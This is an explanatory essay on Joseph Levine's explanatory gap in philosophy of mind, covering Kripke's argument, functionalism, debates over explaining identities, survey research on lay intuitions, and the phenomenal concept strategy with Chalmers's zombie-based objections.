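# Levine's explanatory gap between brain processes and conscious experience

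## What did Levine argue in 1983?

The explanatory gap is the failure of physical facts, or of facts about how a mind functions, to explain why a conscious experience feels the way it does. The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the phrase in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), an eight-page paper. The paper shaped much of the later debate over whether the mind is physical, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Quality and Content*, a later collection of his papers.

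If neuroscientists established that pain is identical to a certain brain process, they could explain how an injury causes pain and how pain makes a person pull away. Levine argued that they still could not explain why that process feels like pain rather than like something else. He allowed that the identity might be true, and wrote that nobody can conclude from his argument that materialism is false.

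### Materialism, identity theory and functionalism

Materialism, also called physicalism, is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or consists wholly of physical things. In the 1950s U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart developed a specific form of materialism about the mind, the identity theory. It holds that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, so that pain, in the stock example, is the firing of C-fibers. This is stronger than saying that the two always occur together. Place compared it to the discovery that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Critics objected that "sensation" doesn't mean the same as "brain process". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, Place replied that "lightning" doesn't mean the same as "motion of electric charges" either. People learn about lightning by looking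 and about the charges through theory and experiment, but the lightning and the motion of the charges are the same thing.

By the time Levine wrote, functionalism had become the most popular kind of materialism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version for pain, as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. C-fiber firing may play this role in humans. If some silicon-based state played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Functionalists usually compare the mind to software and the nervous system to hardware.

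Both theories must account for qualitative character, which is how an experience feels to the one who has it, such as the way a pain hurts or a ripe apple looks. Philosophers also call these qualities "qualia".

"Pain is C-fiber firing" is false as physiology, but this doesn't affect Levine's argument. Real C-fibers are slow nerve fibers outside the brain. According to *Skin innervation and its in vitro modeling*, they carry the prolonged, burning pain that follows an injury, while faster fibers carry the first prick. *Affective touch reduces histamine evoked itch experience* reports that they also carry itch. Saul Kripke, whose argument in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) Levine adapted, admitted to knowing virtually nothing about C-fibers except that people said their stimulation went along with pain. As Polger and Sufka (2004) point out in *Closing the Gap on Pain*, "C-fiber" in these discussions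 is a placeholder for whatever a future neuroscience supplies, and Levine's question would still apply to that process.

### Kripke's argument against the identity theory

Descartes had argued that the mind could exist without the body and must therefore be distinct from it. Kripke revived this argument using ideas from the philosophy of language.

A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible world (every way things could have been) in which that thing exists, and never picks out anything else. Names are the clearest cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* discusses Kripke's example of "Hesperus", a name people gave to a body they saw in the evening, and "Phosphorus", a name they gave to one they saw in the morning. They learned only by observation that both are Venus. But both names pick out Venus in every possible world where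 it exists, and Venus could hardly have failed to be Venus, so Hesperus could not have failed to be Phosphorus. An identity between rigid designators is therefore necessary if true, even when people can discover it only by observation.

A description, by contrast, can pick out different objects in different possible circumstances. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" actually picks out Venus, but it might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus. The statement that Hesperus is the brightest such object is therefore contingent, meaning that it is true but might have been false.

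Identity theorists had generally taken their own claim to be contingent. Kripke thought they had in mind something like the identity of Benjamin Franklin with the inventor of bifocals, and he argued that the model does not fit. Franklin could have lived without inventing anything. A pain could not have existed without being a pain. "Pain" is rigid, then, and so are "C-fiber firing", "heat" and "the motion of molecules". Here are the two identities that Levine goes on to compare:

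- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibers.

The claims that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibers are necessary if true, yet both seem as if they could have been false. It seems easy to imagine heat without moving molecules, or C-fibers firing in a creature that feels no pain. Levine calls this impression felt contingency, and anyone who accepts the identities has to explain why it is mistaken.

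This is not hard with heat. Someone who tries to imagine heat without molecular motion really imagines a different phenomenon that affects people's senses the way heat does, which is possible. There could also be molecular motion that nobody feels as hot, because the creatures on the planet have different senses or because there are no creatures. A fire there would still be hot. In both cases, the person imagines heat separated from the sensation it causes in observers, while heat itself remains molecular motion.

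Pain cannot be separated from how it feels. Any state that feels exactly like pain is pain, and for Kripke, a state that nobody feels as pain is not pain. So someone who imagines the feeling without the C-fibers has imagined pain without the C-fibers, and we cannot redescribe them as having imagined something else.

Kripke also puts the contrast as a story about creation. To make heat, God need only set the molecules moving. Making creatures who feel that motion as heat is a separate task. To make C-fiber stimulation, God need only make creatures with C-fibers and stimulate them. But then there seems to be a job left, which is to let the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, and not as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing. If that really is a further job, the stimulation could have existed without the pain, and the two are not identical. The whole argument runs:

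1. "Pain" and "C-fiber firing" are rigid designators.
2. An identity between rigid designators is necessary if true.
3. So if pain is C-fiber firing, neither could exist without the other.
4. It seems that each could exist without the other, and nobody can explain this impression away as they can for heat.
5. So pain is not C-fiber firing.

Kripke said that his considerations count heavily against the usual forms of materialism, but he did not think they were conclusive. He allowed that materialists might still have a reply, even though the usual ones are unavailable.

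One possible reply to Kripke is to distinguish pain from the feeling of pain. Some identity theorists hold that consciousness is the brain's perception of its own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, on this view, a person could be aware of a damaged tooth and agitated by it without being aware of that awareness, and so could have a pain without feeling it as pain. This reply requires accepting that pains can be unfelt, and readers who reject that will side with Kripke.

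A blunter reply matters more for Levine. A materialist can say that felt contingency reflects only what people are able to imagine, which is a poor guide to what is possible. Kripke himself had insisted on that distinction. Before astronomers settled the matter, Hesperus might, for all anyone knew, have turned out not to be Phosphorus, even though it was necessarily Phosphorus. The materialist can say the same of pain and the brain state it is identified with. Levine concedes that a materialist can hold this position, so he doesn't think Kripke's argument entirely succeeds, but he thinks a materialist who holds it should be uneasy.

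### The turn to explanation

Even if both identities are true and necessary, it is fair to ask why a proper description of the case removes the impression of contingency for heat but not for pain. Levine answers that the heat identity explains everything there was to explain about heat, while the pain identity leaves something about pain unexplained.

Before there was a physics of heat, people understood it as whatever gives us sensations of warmth, makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, makes some gases rise, and so on. Levine claims that this causal role is all there is to the ordinary notion of heat. Physics and chemistry then show how moving molecules could produce each of these effects. For instance, faster-moving mercury atoms push one another further apart, so the column climbs. Once every effect has a mechanism, nothing is left to explain about why molecular motion is heat.

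Pain has a causal role too. It warns of damage and makes people avoid whatever they think will cause more. In Levine's simplified physiological account, a sharp piece of metal punctures the skin and excites certain nerve endings. These excite the C-fibers, which set off mechanisms of avoidance, and the hand jerks back. Levine says this is a real explanation. It accounts for how pain plays its causal role, including why punctures lead to withdrawal and how a state of the body serves as an alarm.

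The ordinary concept of pain includes more than its causal role. It also includes how pain feels, and the causal account, from puncture to withdrawal, doesn't explain why the state in between should feel that way. Levine finds nothing in C-fiber firing that makes it "fit" the feel of pain any better than it would fit some other feel. Identifying pain with C-fiber firing therefore makes the way pain feels "merely a brute fact".

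One could object that heat also has a characteristic feel, which molecular motion doesn't explain either. Levine agrees, and says this supports his argument. The warmth someone feels by a fire is an experience in that person, so asking why molecular motion should feel warm is again a question about experience. He acknowledges Thomas Nagel's influence here. Nagel had observed that science can set aside how an ordinary substance appears by treating the appearance as an effect on human minds, but cannot do so when the appearance is itself what needs explaining.

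Levine suspected that the point was easier to see with color. The physical story of seeing red, R, covers the wavelengths that the retina detects and the receptors and processors that distinguish them from other wavelengths. G is the corresponding story for green. Someone who knows R and G in full can explain how a person sorts ripe McIntosh apples from ripe cucumbers. But R does not explain why looking at the apple is like *this*, and not like looking at the cucumber. As evidence, Levine noted that it seems just as easy to imagine G underlying the apple experience as R underlying it.

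Color is the stronger of Levine's two examples, because the pain example is more open to criticism. Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap* (2022), reads Levine as asking why a physical process goes with one feeling rather than another. She thinks this question often has an answer. Pain feels unpleasant, and unpleasantness makes creatures avoid things, so the feeling of pain suits its role in a way that a delightful feeling would not. This seems right, and it counts against any claim that any other feeling would have done equally well. But her explanation uses the feeling of pain to explain avoidance, whereas Levine wanted to know how the activity of nerve cells explains the feeling. Farkas expects the fit between role and feeling to close much of the gap, though probably not all of it. With color, it is much less clear what role the look of red would suit that the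 look of green would not.

### Why functionalism leaves the gap open

A functionalist might hope that Kripke's argument doesn't apply to them. It targets the claim that pain is one particular kind of physical state, and functionalists never claimed that. They can also explain why pain without C-fibers is so easy to imagine, since some other mechanism could play the same role.

Levine replies that functionalists also assert an identity. They hold that to be in pain is to be in state F, where F is the complete functional description of pain, which nobody yet has. If Kripke is right about identities, this claim is necessary if true, but it too seems as though it could be false.

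A thought experiment from Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates this. Block imagines an artificial body that looks human on the outside but has radio links where its brain would be. A billion people in China each carry a two-way radio and follow one simple rule of the form "if the system is in this state and this input arrives, send that output and change the state to that one". Satellites display the current state to everyone. For an hour, the population and the body together have the same functional organization as some particular person. When that person would be in pain, the whole system is in state F. Block thinks there is at least good reason to doubt that the system is then in pain, over and above anything its billion members feel.

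Block admits that intuitions about such a strange object are shaky. He remarks that a lump of gray tissue doesn't look very likely to have experiences either, and that people set aside their doubts about brains only because they know that they have brains and have experiences. This shakiness doesn't undermine Levine's argument, which requires only that it be possible, or seem possible, for the nation to realize F without being in pain. If someone who knew everything about F could still sensibly wonder whether the system is in pain, then F doesn't explain the pain.

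A second familiar case, the inverted spectrum, raises the same problem for particular qualities of experience. Two people share a functional description, so both call apples red and cucumbers green, and no behavioral test distinguishes them. Yet when one looks at an apple, he has the experience the other has when she looks at a cucumber. If that is possible, functional organization does not determine which quality an experience has.

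Some functionalists (Levine cites Sydney Shoemaker) replied that the right functional organization is enough for having experiences, but that the physical material realizing it determines what those experiences are like. On this view, the two people in the inverted spectrum case have different experiences because their brains differ physically. This accounts for the case, but it again identifies a particular feel with a particular physical state, so it faces all of Kripke's objections to the identity theory.

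A functionalist who dislikes that result can identify the feel of pain with the functional role itself. Levine thinks this still leaves open why the kind of state that does what pain does, whatever its physical basis, should feel the way pain feels. Chemistry and physics fully answer the parallel question about heat, which is why the motion of molecules plays the physical role it does, but we have no comparable body of knowledge that answers the question about pain.

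### How the gap produces the impression of contingency

Levine uses this gap to explain the impression Kripke relied on, that pain and C-fiber firing could occur separately. If nothing about C-fiber firing explains why it feels the way it does, a person can easily imagine either the firing or the feeling without the other. Heat is different because the motion of molecules explains everything there is to explain about it, so someone who is clear about what they are imagining can't make sense of heat without that motion, or the motion without heat. Levine finds the same thought in John Locke, who held that God attached our simple sensations to the motions of tiny particles and could have attached them differently.

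Levine reversed the direction of Kripke's argument. Kripke began with the fact that people can conceive of pain without C-fiber firing, took this as a sign that one could exist without the other, and concluded that they are two things. Levine argued that people can conceive of this because they lack an explanation of how the two are connected. That lack of understanding doesn't by itself show whether pain and C-fiber firing are two things or one, so they might be the same process even if people can always imagine one without the other.

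Levine supports this diagnosis indirectly. He offers the gap as the best explanation of why statements identifying experiences with brain processes still seem as if they could have been false, when other scientific identities stop seeming that way. He says that even a materialist who dismisses this intuition must explain why it arises in these cases in particular.

### What Levine concludes about materialism

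Levine concludes that statements identifying experiences with physical or functional states leave a significant explanatory gap and, as a corollary, that nobody can determine exactly which of those statements are true. He does not conclude that any of them is false, or that experience is non-physical. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Frank Jackson and David Chalmers among those who think such a gap justifies some form of dualism, and Levine among those who deny that it does.

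Levine calls his argument a weaker attack on materialism than Kripke's, but one that better captures why many philosophers are uneasy about the view. He takes materialism to imply that physical mechanisms can make every higher-level phenomenon intelligible, leaving unexplained facts, such as the value of the gravitational constant, only in basic physics. An unexplained link between nerve cell activity and pain would conflict with this view, even though the two could still be identical.

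A materialist can therefore keep their position, but must accept the gap. At the end of the paper, Levine says he sees only one way to escape the gap and keep materialism, which is to deny or dissolve the intuition on which the whole argument rests. He believes this would mean taking a more "eliminationist" view of qualia than many materialists are prepared to take, one closer to saying that experience has no such extra feature to explain. He is not optimistic, because the intuition has proved surprisingly hard to get rid of, and he writes that the mind/body problem will remain as long as the intuition does.

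## Is it fair to demand an explanation of an identity?

If "pain is C-fiber firing" leaves the feel of pain unexplained, Levine needs to say what would count as explaining it. The best-known account of explanation at the time was Carl Hempel's, on which someone explains an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the situation. Levine saw that this account would not help him. We can deduce that Maria is in pain from "pain is C-fiber firing" and the fact that her C-fibers are firing. But anyone who wondered why the firing feels like pain will still wonder, because the deduction assumes the statement that puzzled them.

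Levine wanted an account of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, and rules for when it is inappropriate to ask for further explanation. He admitted that he had no such theory. The lack of rules matters most, because every explanation stops somewhere.

### Brute facts and the gravitational constant

The laws of gravity explain why things fall. They include a constant, G, which sets how strongly two masses attract each other, and as far as Levine knew, its value doesn't follow from any deeper law. Yet we don't feel that physicists have left something out. If we can accept the value of G as a brute fact, why not also accept as a brute fact that a certain brain process feels like pain?

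Levine replies that the gravitational constant, G, applies to any two masses, whereas consciousness appears only in highly organized systems. He thinks it would be odd for a new unexplained fact to arise in such systems.

This works well against someone who wants to add "C-fiber firing produces pain" to the basic laws of nature. The new law would be about cells, each containing trillions of atoms, while the other basic laws are about things like mass and charge. Seeger calls such a move ad hoc in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine’s Explanatory Gap Argument*, and that seems right.

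The argument works less well against an identity theorist. As Seeger notes, materialism is a claim about what exists, and a materialist can deny that it implies anything about what people are able to explain. An identity also differs from G, which could presumably have had another value. If pain is C-fiber firing, it could not have been anything else, and there is no second thing for a law to connect it to. So the identity theorist can say that she hasn't added a brute fact to psychology. To answer her, Levine has to show that the identity leaves something unexplained in a way that other scientific identities don't.

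### Deriving the boiling point of water

In *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), Levine proposed that a reduction explains a phenomenon if someone who grasps the underlying facts can no longer conceive of the phenomenon failing to occur. The chemical explanation of water meets this standard. We can conceive of some other substance that looks and behaves like water, but Levine claims that we can't conceive of H2O failing to behave like water while the rest of chemistry stays the same. With pain and C-fiber firing, however, we can conceive of either one without the other.

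Levine's example is why water boils at 212°F (100°C) at sea level. Water molecules attract one another and move at various speeds. Some fast ones near the surface escape into the air, which is evaporation. The escaping molecules exert vapor pressure, which depends on how strongly the molecules attract one another. Heating the water raises the molecules' average kinetic energy, and the vapor pressure rises with it. When the vapor pressure equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form inside the liquid and burst at the surface.

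The conclusion is about water and boiling, while the chemistry is about molecules, forces and energies, so some premises have to connect the two vocabularies. Seeger sets them out. Slightly simplified, the derivation runs:

1. At a certain average kinetic energy, H2O molecules behave in the way just described.
2. A liquid whose molecules behave that way is boiling, and that average kinetic energy is a temperature of 100°C.
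3. So H2O boils at 100°C. By similar steps, it freezes at 0°C, is liquid at room temperature, and so on.
4. Water is whatever substance around here boils at 100°C, freezes at 0°C, is liquid at room temperature, and so on.
5. So H2O is water, and water boils at 100°C.

Premise 4 has no counterpart for pain. It describes water by what water does, which gives chemists something to match. A parallel derivation would need a premise of the form "the feel of pain is whatever does such-and-such". Some functionalists accept a premise like that, and for them there is no gap. Levine rejects it because we can conceive of a state that does everything pain does and has no feel. We also seem to pick out the feel of pain directly, whereas we pick out water by signs such as its being clear and liquid. So a neuroscientist could derive that C-fiber firing makes a hand jerk back from a pin, but not that it hurts.

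The water derivation also has weak points. Levine conceded that he had no theory of concepts to support premise 4. If every belief about water is part of the concept, then chemists changed the concept each time they learned something, and what they discovered was no longer about water. If only some beliefs are part of it, nobody has a good way to say which ones.

Premise 2 raises a similar worry. Some connecting principles do seem knowable by reflection alone, such as that a disc rotates around a point if all its parts revolve around that point. Seeger suspects that "An object is transparent if light rays pass through it" is not one of them, though it seems to be, because it relies on people's discovery that we can see through things when they let light pass. If reductions in chemistry also rely on empirical identities, they are not deductions from chemistry and the meanings of words alone,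 and the contrast with pain is less sharp than Levine needs.

### Do identities have explanations?

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker pressed this objection in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). They deny that anyone derives facts about water or heat from physics by analyzing concepts. In a passage that Seeger quotes, they say that we accept that heat is molecular kinetic energy because this lets us explain facts we could not otherwise explain, such as why heating water makes it boil. A mere correlation between heat and molecular motion would not explain them. On their view, scientists adopt the identity as a premise, without deriving it from anything, because it makes the whole theory simpler and more powerful.

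An identity theorist can then treat pain in the same way. Suppose researchers find that pain and a certain brain process always occur together. The simplest hypothesis is that they are one thing, which also explains how pain can move a hand, since the brain process does. If someone asks why pain is that process, Block and Stalnaker answer, "Identities don't have explanations." In their example, we can ask how anyone knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, or why Clemens used another name. Once those questions are answered, there is no further question of why Twain was Clemens, because they are one man.

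This objection is decisive against a demand to know why a thing is itself, and Levine accepts it. In a later essay quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he says that when an identity statement is true, "we have one item here, not two."

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reply that Block and Stalnaker conflate two issues. Even if an identity needs nothing further in the world to make it true, people may be able to deduce it from other facts. Someone who knew every detail of Clemens's life, including which books he published under the name "Mark Twain", could deduce that he was Twain. Someone who accepted all those details but insisted that Twain never existed would be disagreeing only about words. Similarly, someone who knew everything DNA does in reproduction and development could deduce that genes are DNA.

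This kind of deduction doesn't require definitions. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with a case of the sort Edmund Gettier made famous. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. People who understand the word "know" can tell that Smith doesn't know what he inferred, although philosophers had tried for forty years without agreeing on a definition of knowledge. If people can also apply the word "water" without a definition, Levine doesn't need the list of properties in premise 4, only the weaker claim that people who have the concept can recognize water from a full enough description.

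Block and Stalnaker had anticipated this, and objected that these armchair judgments depend on scientific beliefs people have absorbed, such as the belief that the world is fairly simple. Chalmers and Jackson answer that people can also say what would count as water in an imagined world where that belief is false, so the belief can't be what justifies their judgments. This is a good reply if people's judgments about such remote cases are reliable.

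Their deduction starts from all the truths of microphysics, a statement that nothing else exists, a marker of where and when the reasoner is, and every truth about what anyone's experiences are like. They include the truths about experience because being hot or red may partly be a matter of causing certain experiences. So they have not shown that facts about water follow from physics alone. If their argument works, the other ordinary facts about nature follow once the facts about experience are included, and any gap that remains elsewhere comes from the gap about experience.

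That is enough for Levine's contrast. If facts about experience don't follow from the physical facts, an identity between pain and a brain process would be unlike the others, because we would have to accept it without being able to deduce it. Chalmers and Jackson point out that it would then play the same part in explanations as a dualist's basic law connecting brain and mind, even though the materialist calls it an identity.

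Levine's later answer concedes more to Block and Stalnaker. According to Seeger, by the late 1990s he had accepted that the identity of water with H2O does not depend on an analysis of "water", and that we accept the identity for its explanatory power. He kept the contrast with consciousness by calling an identity "gappy" if it still makes sense to ask for an explanation of it. It is hard to make sense of someone who knows the chemistry and still asks why water is H2O, but someone who knows all the neuroscience can still sensibly ask why C-fiber firing feels the way it does.

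Seeger objects that this won't convince a materialist, who will want to know what makes one identity gappy and the other not. Levine did offer a further argument, in a 1998 paper and in his book *Purple Haze* (2001). One answer Seeger suggests is that our concept of water tells us what water does, while our concept of how pain feels doesn't tell us what pain does. This answer brings back premise 4, so Levine probably needs some version of it, though the weak version defended by Chalmers and Jackson may be enough. Block and Stalnaker are right that nobody has to explain why a thing is itself. But it is fair to ask how the physical facts determine what a state feels like, since the corresponding question about water has an answer, at least once the facts about experience are given.

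### Prediction and control as a standard of explanation

In *Purple Haze*, Levine still ties explanation to deduction. He says that we understand something when we can see why, given the facts cited, it had to happen. Many philosophers of science would reject this standard. McKilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) describes them as asking for prediction and control. On this view, a good explanation of a system lets researchers predict how it will behave in new conditions and fix it when it breaks.

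They also distrust the feeling of having understood. McKilliam gives the example of a four-year-old who asks why snowflakes have six sides. The true answer, which concerns the angle between the atoms in a water molecule, means nothing to her, but a story about elves who make snowflakes and like the number six might satisfy her completely.

If prediction and control are enough, neuroscientists could one day explain pain by predicting who will feel it, and what kind, and by learning how to stop it. Biologists rarely provide strict deductions either. But Levine asks whether even an ideal reasoner could deduce how pain feels from the facts about nerve cells, not whether an explanation feels satisfying. McKilliam accepts that changing the standard for explanation sidesteps this question. Elsewhere in science, larger-scale facts do seem to follow from the underlying mechanisms, even when nobody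 writes out the deduction. The gap is therefore no reason to call a predictive science of pain a failure, but such a science could succeed completely and leave the gap open.

### Is the gap only an intuition that mind and brain are distinct?

In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, the materialist David Papineau argues that the impression of a gap is just an intuitive conviction that dualism, the view that mind and brain are distinct, is true. He thinks our inability to deduce conscious experience from brain processes has little to do with this impression. He accepts that we can learn only by investigation, never by reflection, which brain process pain is, and this doesn't trouble him.

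As part of his evidence, Papineau points out that people ask how brain processes "give rise to" consciousness. Fire gives rise to smoke, he remarks, but H2O doesn't give rise to water. One thing can give rise to another only if the two are distinct, so people who ask the question this way assume dualism before they try to answer it.

This would explain why "Why does it feel like that?" still seems to make sense even when the neuroscience is complete. The person asking may profess materialism without quite believing it. Levine thinks instead that pain and the brain process seem separable because the explanation is missing. He can point to heat and motion, which seem less separable once we have the explanation. Papineau can answer that nobody was firmly convinced that heat and motion were distinct in the first place.

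If the conviction is as natural as Papineau supposes, surveys should find it. Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021) reports four studies with people recruited online. The "hard problem" is Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining how and why physical processes come with experience. In the first study, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that its location determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a parallel story about water and H2O. Of the 58, 81% agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain just is that activity. Their ratings for pain and water did not differ significantly. A second study, with 64 people, varied how much of the science they read. The figures were 81% and 77%, but agreement was somewhat lower for pain than for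 water.

The wording made a large difference. When 60 other people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective and that the relation between them is controversial, only 47% agreed that the activity fully explains pain, and 57% agreed that pain just is the activity. Many of those who rejected the identity said brain science was still too immature, which is not Levine's reason. In the last study, of 119 people, those who thought the science good and complete were less likely to see a problem. A tendency to reflect or to attend to one's own feelings made no significant difference.

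Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread and that this suggests there is no hard problem. The first conclusion is reasonable for the pain cases tested, but the second goes too far. People who agree that brain activity "fully explains" pain may mean only that it causes pain, and Díaz grants that there may be better ways to ask about the relevant kind of explanation.

The last study also included a statement much closer to Levine's claim, that neural activity "cannot explain what is like to feel pain". Participants leaned slightly toward agreement, with an average rating of 4.33 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. The same group also leaned toward saying that pain just is neural activity, at 4.66. These averages resemble Levine's position, which allows that pain is neural activity but denies that this explains how pain feels. But they don't show that the same individuals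 held both views, and people who thought the brain could not explain pain tended to think that pain was something different from neural activity (a correlation of 0.53). Papineau would expect this correlation because he thinks the belief that they differ produces the sense of a gap. Levine would also expect it, because he thinks the gap leads people to believe that they differ.

A more recent survey, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), found that people generally regarded digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to call consciousness non-physical. Dualist intuitions are evidently common, though many people don't report them. Papineau can reply that a person may sincerely endorse materialism on a questionnaire and still find dualism intuitive, and neither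 survey rules this out.

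## Can the gap be traced to the way we think about experience?

Many materialists accept that there is an explanatory gap but think it comes from our concepts. On their view, pain and a certain brain process are one thing, and people have two ways of thinking about it that reasoning cannot connect. Daniel Stoljar named this reply the phenomenal concept strategy in 2005. A phenomenal concept is one a person uses to think of an experience in terms of how it feels. In an example from Balog's *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem* (2012), someone throws a frisbee, notices a familiar feeling in her shoulder and thinks that she has felt *this* before.

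In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls the strategy perhaps the most attractive option for materialists, because it lets them accept that consciousness is real and take seriously the intuitions that make it puzzling, but he thinks it can't work.

### One property, two concepts

Two thought experiments dominate this debate. In one, by Frank Jackson, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact, including all those about color vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Since she already knew every physical fact, it seems that some facts are not physical.

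The other thought experiment concerns a zombie, an imagined being that is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of zombies, meaning that we can't rule them out by reasoning alone, and that zombies are therefore possible. If they are possible, materialism is false, because the physical facts don't guarantee experience.

Materialists who use the phenomenal concept strategy agree that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable. But they say that Mary learns a new way to think about a state she already knew under its scientific description. On their view, she could not have reasoned her way to it in her room because phenomenal concepts are what Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, call "conceptually isolated". Reflection alone could not reveal any connection between an isolated concept and physical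 or functional concepts. The concept *red* isn't isolated, because although people apply it directly to what they see, they also connect it with surfaces and take account of the lighting.

If phenomenal concepts are isolated, we should expect a gap. However much neuroscience a person learns, she can still think that all of it might be true while *this* feeling is absent or different. Zombies are conceivable for the same reason.

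The strategy requires a concept that picks out a brain state directly, without going through another property. Having two concepts for one thing is not enough. The concepts of water and H2O also differ, but people pick out water by its outward signs. If they picked out a brain state in a similar way, by its painful feel, that feel would be a property over and above the brain state, and the materialist would have to explain it instead.

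### Four accounts of phenomenal concepts

In a classic 1990 paper, Brian Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A hiker can recognize a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same kind of cactus. The hiker recognizes the cactus by the experience it causes in him, and causing that experience is a different property from being that kind of cactus. Loar thought experiences are special because the property we recognize is also the property we recognize it by.

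Christopher Hill, developing a suggestion of Nagel's, argued that phenomenal and physical concepts belong to different mental faculties and play different roles in reasoning. If so, we should expect to be unable to reason from one to the other, even if both refer to the same property.

John Perry compares phenomenal concepts to "now" and "I". Someone could know the complete history of the world, with every event dated, and still not know what time it is now. Nobody concludes that "now" refers to an extra time. Similarly, Mary might learn that she is in *this* state, where "this" picks out an ordinary brain state.

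Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation. They have the form "that state: ___", and an actual experience, or an image of one, fills the blank as a word fills the space between quotation marks. Mary could not form the phenomenal concept of red in her room because she had no such experience to put in the blank. He doesn't think this fully accounts for the impression of a gap, which he attributes to the conviction that mind and brain are distinct.

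Balog defends a version of the quotational account. The word "dog" means the same in pencil as in ink, and similarly it doesn't matter which pattern of nerve activity carries someone's concept of water. But she proposes that the "mental ink" does matter for a concept like *pain*. When a person thinks about a pain she is having, the pain is part of the thought, which is why the thought refers to pain. That would explain why we seem to know our own experiences so directly.

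Some philosophers doubt that Mary lacks a concept at all. Derek Ball argued in 2009 that people can possess concepts of color experience partly by belonging to a community that uses them. If so, Mary might have acquired the concept by reading and talking in her room. Alter replies in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* that both Jackson's argument and the materialist response can survive this objection with modest changes. Michael Tye, who had earlier defended a recognitional account, gave his 2009 book the subtitle *Materialism without Phenomenal Concepts*.

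### Chalmers's master argument

Chalmers tries to refute every version at once. Each one attributes some key psychological feature to people, which he calls C. For Loar, C is having a special kind of recognitional concept, and for Papineau it is having quotational ones. The strategy then requires three things:

- People actually have C.
- C explains our epistemic situation with regard to consciousness.
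- C can itself be explained in physical terms.

By a person's epistemic situation, Chalmers means which of her beliefs are true, which are justified, and which amount to substantial knowledge and not mere trivialities. Without a physical explanation of C, the materialist would have explained one gap by opening another. Slightly rearranged, the argument runs:

1. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks C, or we cannot.
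2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain C.
3. If we cannot, then zombies, as we conceive of them, have C.
4. Zombies do not share our epistemic situation.
5. So if zombies have C, then C does not explain our epistemic situation.
6. So either C has no physical explanation, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

Nothing here assumes that zombies are possible. Chalmers assumes only that they are conceivable, which the materialists he is addressing usually grant.

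Step 2 relies on the standard of explanation that Levine applied to water. Block and Stalnaker would reject that standard, but Chalmers points out that someone who rejects it can also dismiss the original gap, and doesn't need phenomenal concepts to explain it.

Step 4 is more controversial. To defend it, Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary, who leaves her own black-and-white room and sees a tomato. She gains the ability to sort red things by sight, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But she has no experience of red, so Chalmers thinks she makes no discovery that corresponds to Mary's. If both women have C but only Mary makes the discovery, C doesn't explain it.

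This is a serious problem for Perry. Zombie Mary can have the knowledge he describes, so he must say that Mary learns nothing beyond it. Chalmers replies that ignorance of the "now" kind depends on a person's point of view. He could know all the objective facts and still wonder whether he is David Chalmers, but nobody else who knew them could wonder whether David Chalmers is David Chalmers. By contrast, anyone who knew all the physical facts could still wonder what Mary's experience is like. That seems right and suggests that Mary learns more than which state she is in.

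Chalmers tests the quotational account by treating it as an engineering specification. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can embed one of its internal states, N, in a representation of the form "that state: N", then replaces N with a state M that is made differently but does the same job. Nothing in the design suggests that the swap would change what the system knows, so the system has no knowledge of what N is like in itself. If we assume from the start that N is a conscious experience, the system might well know what N is like, but the account then assumes consciousness without explaining it. Chalmers himself defends a quotational account of this kind, which he can do because he isn't a materialist.

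### What would a zombie know?

Katalin Balog argued in 1999 that when a zombie says "I am phenomenally conscious", it says something true, because its word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states. A zombie could then use Chalmers's argument to conclude that materialism is false of its world. Since that world is purely physical, the conclusion would be false, so the argument must be flawed. Balog later accepted that Chalmers can modify his argument to avoid this result.

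Chalmers answers with a debate between two zombie philosophers. One says that zombies are conscious only in the sense that their minds function in certain ways. The other insists that they are conscious in a further sense. If two humans had this debate, Chalmers and the materialists he is addressing would side with the one who insists on the further sense. Chalmers thinks that the zombie who insists on it would be wrong. Many readers will share this intuition, but it assumes that the zombie's words mean what ours do, which Balog denied.

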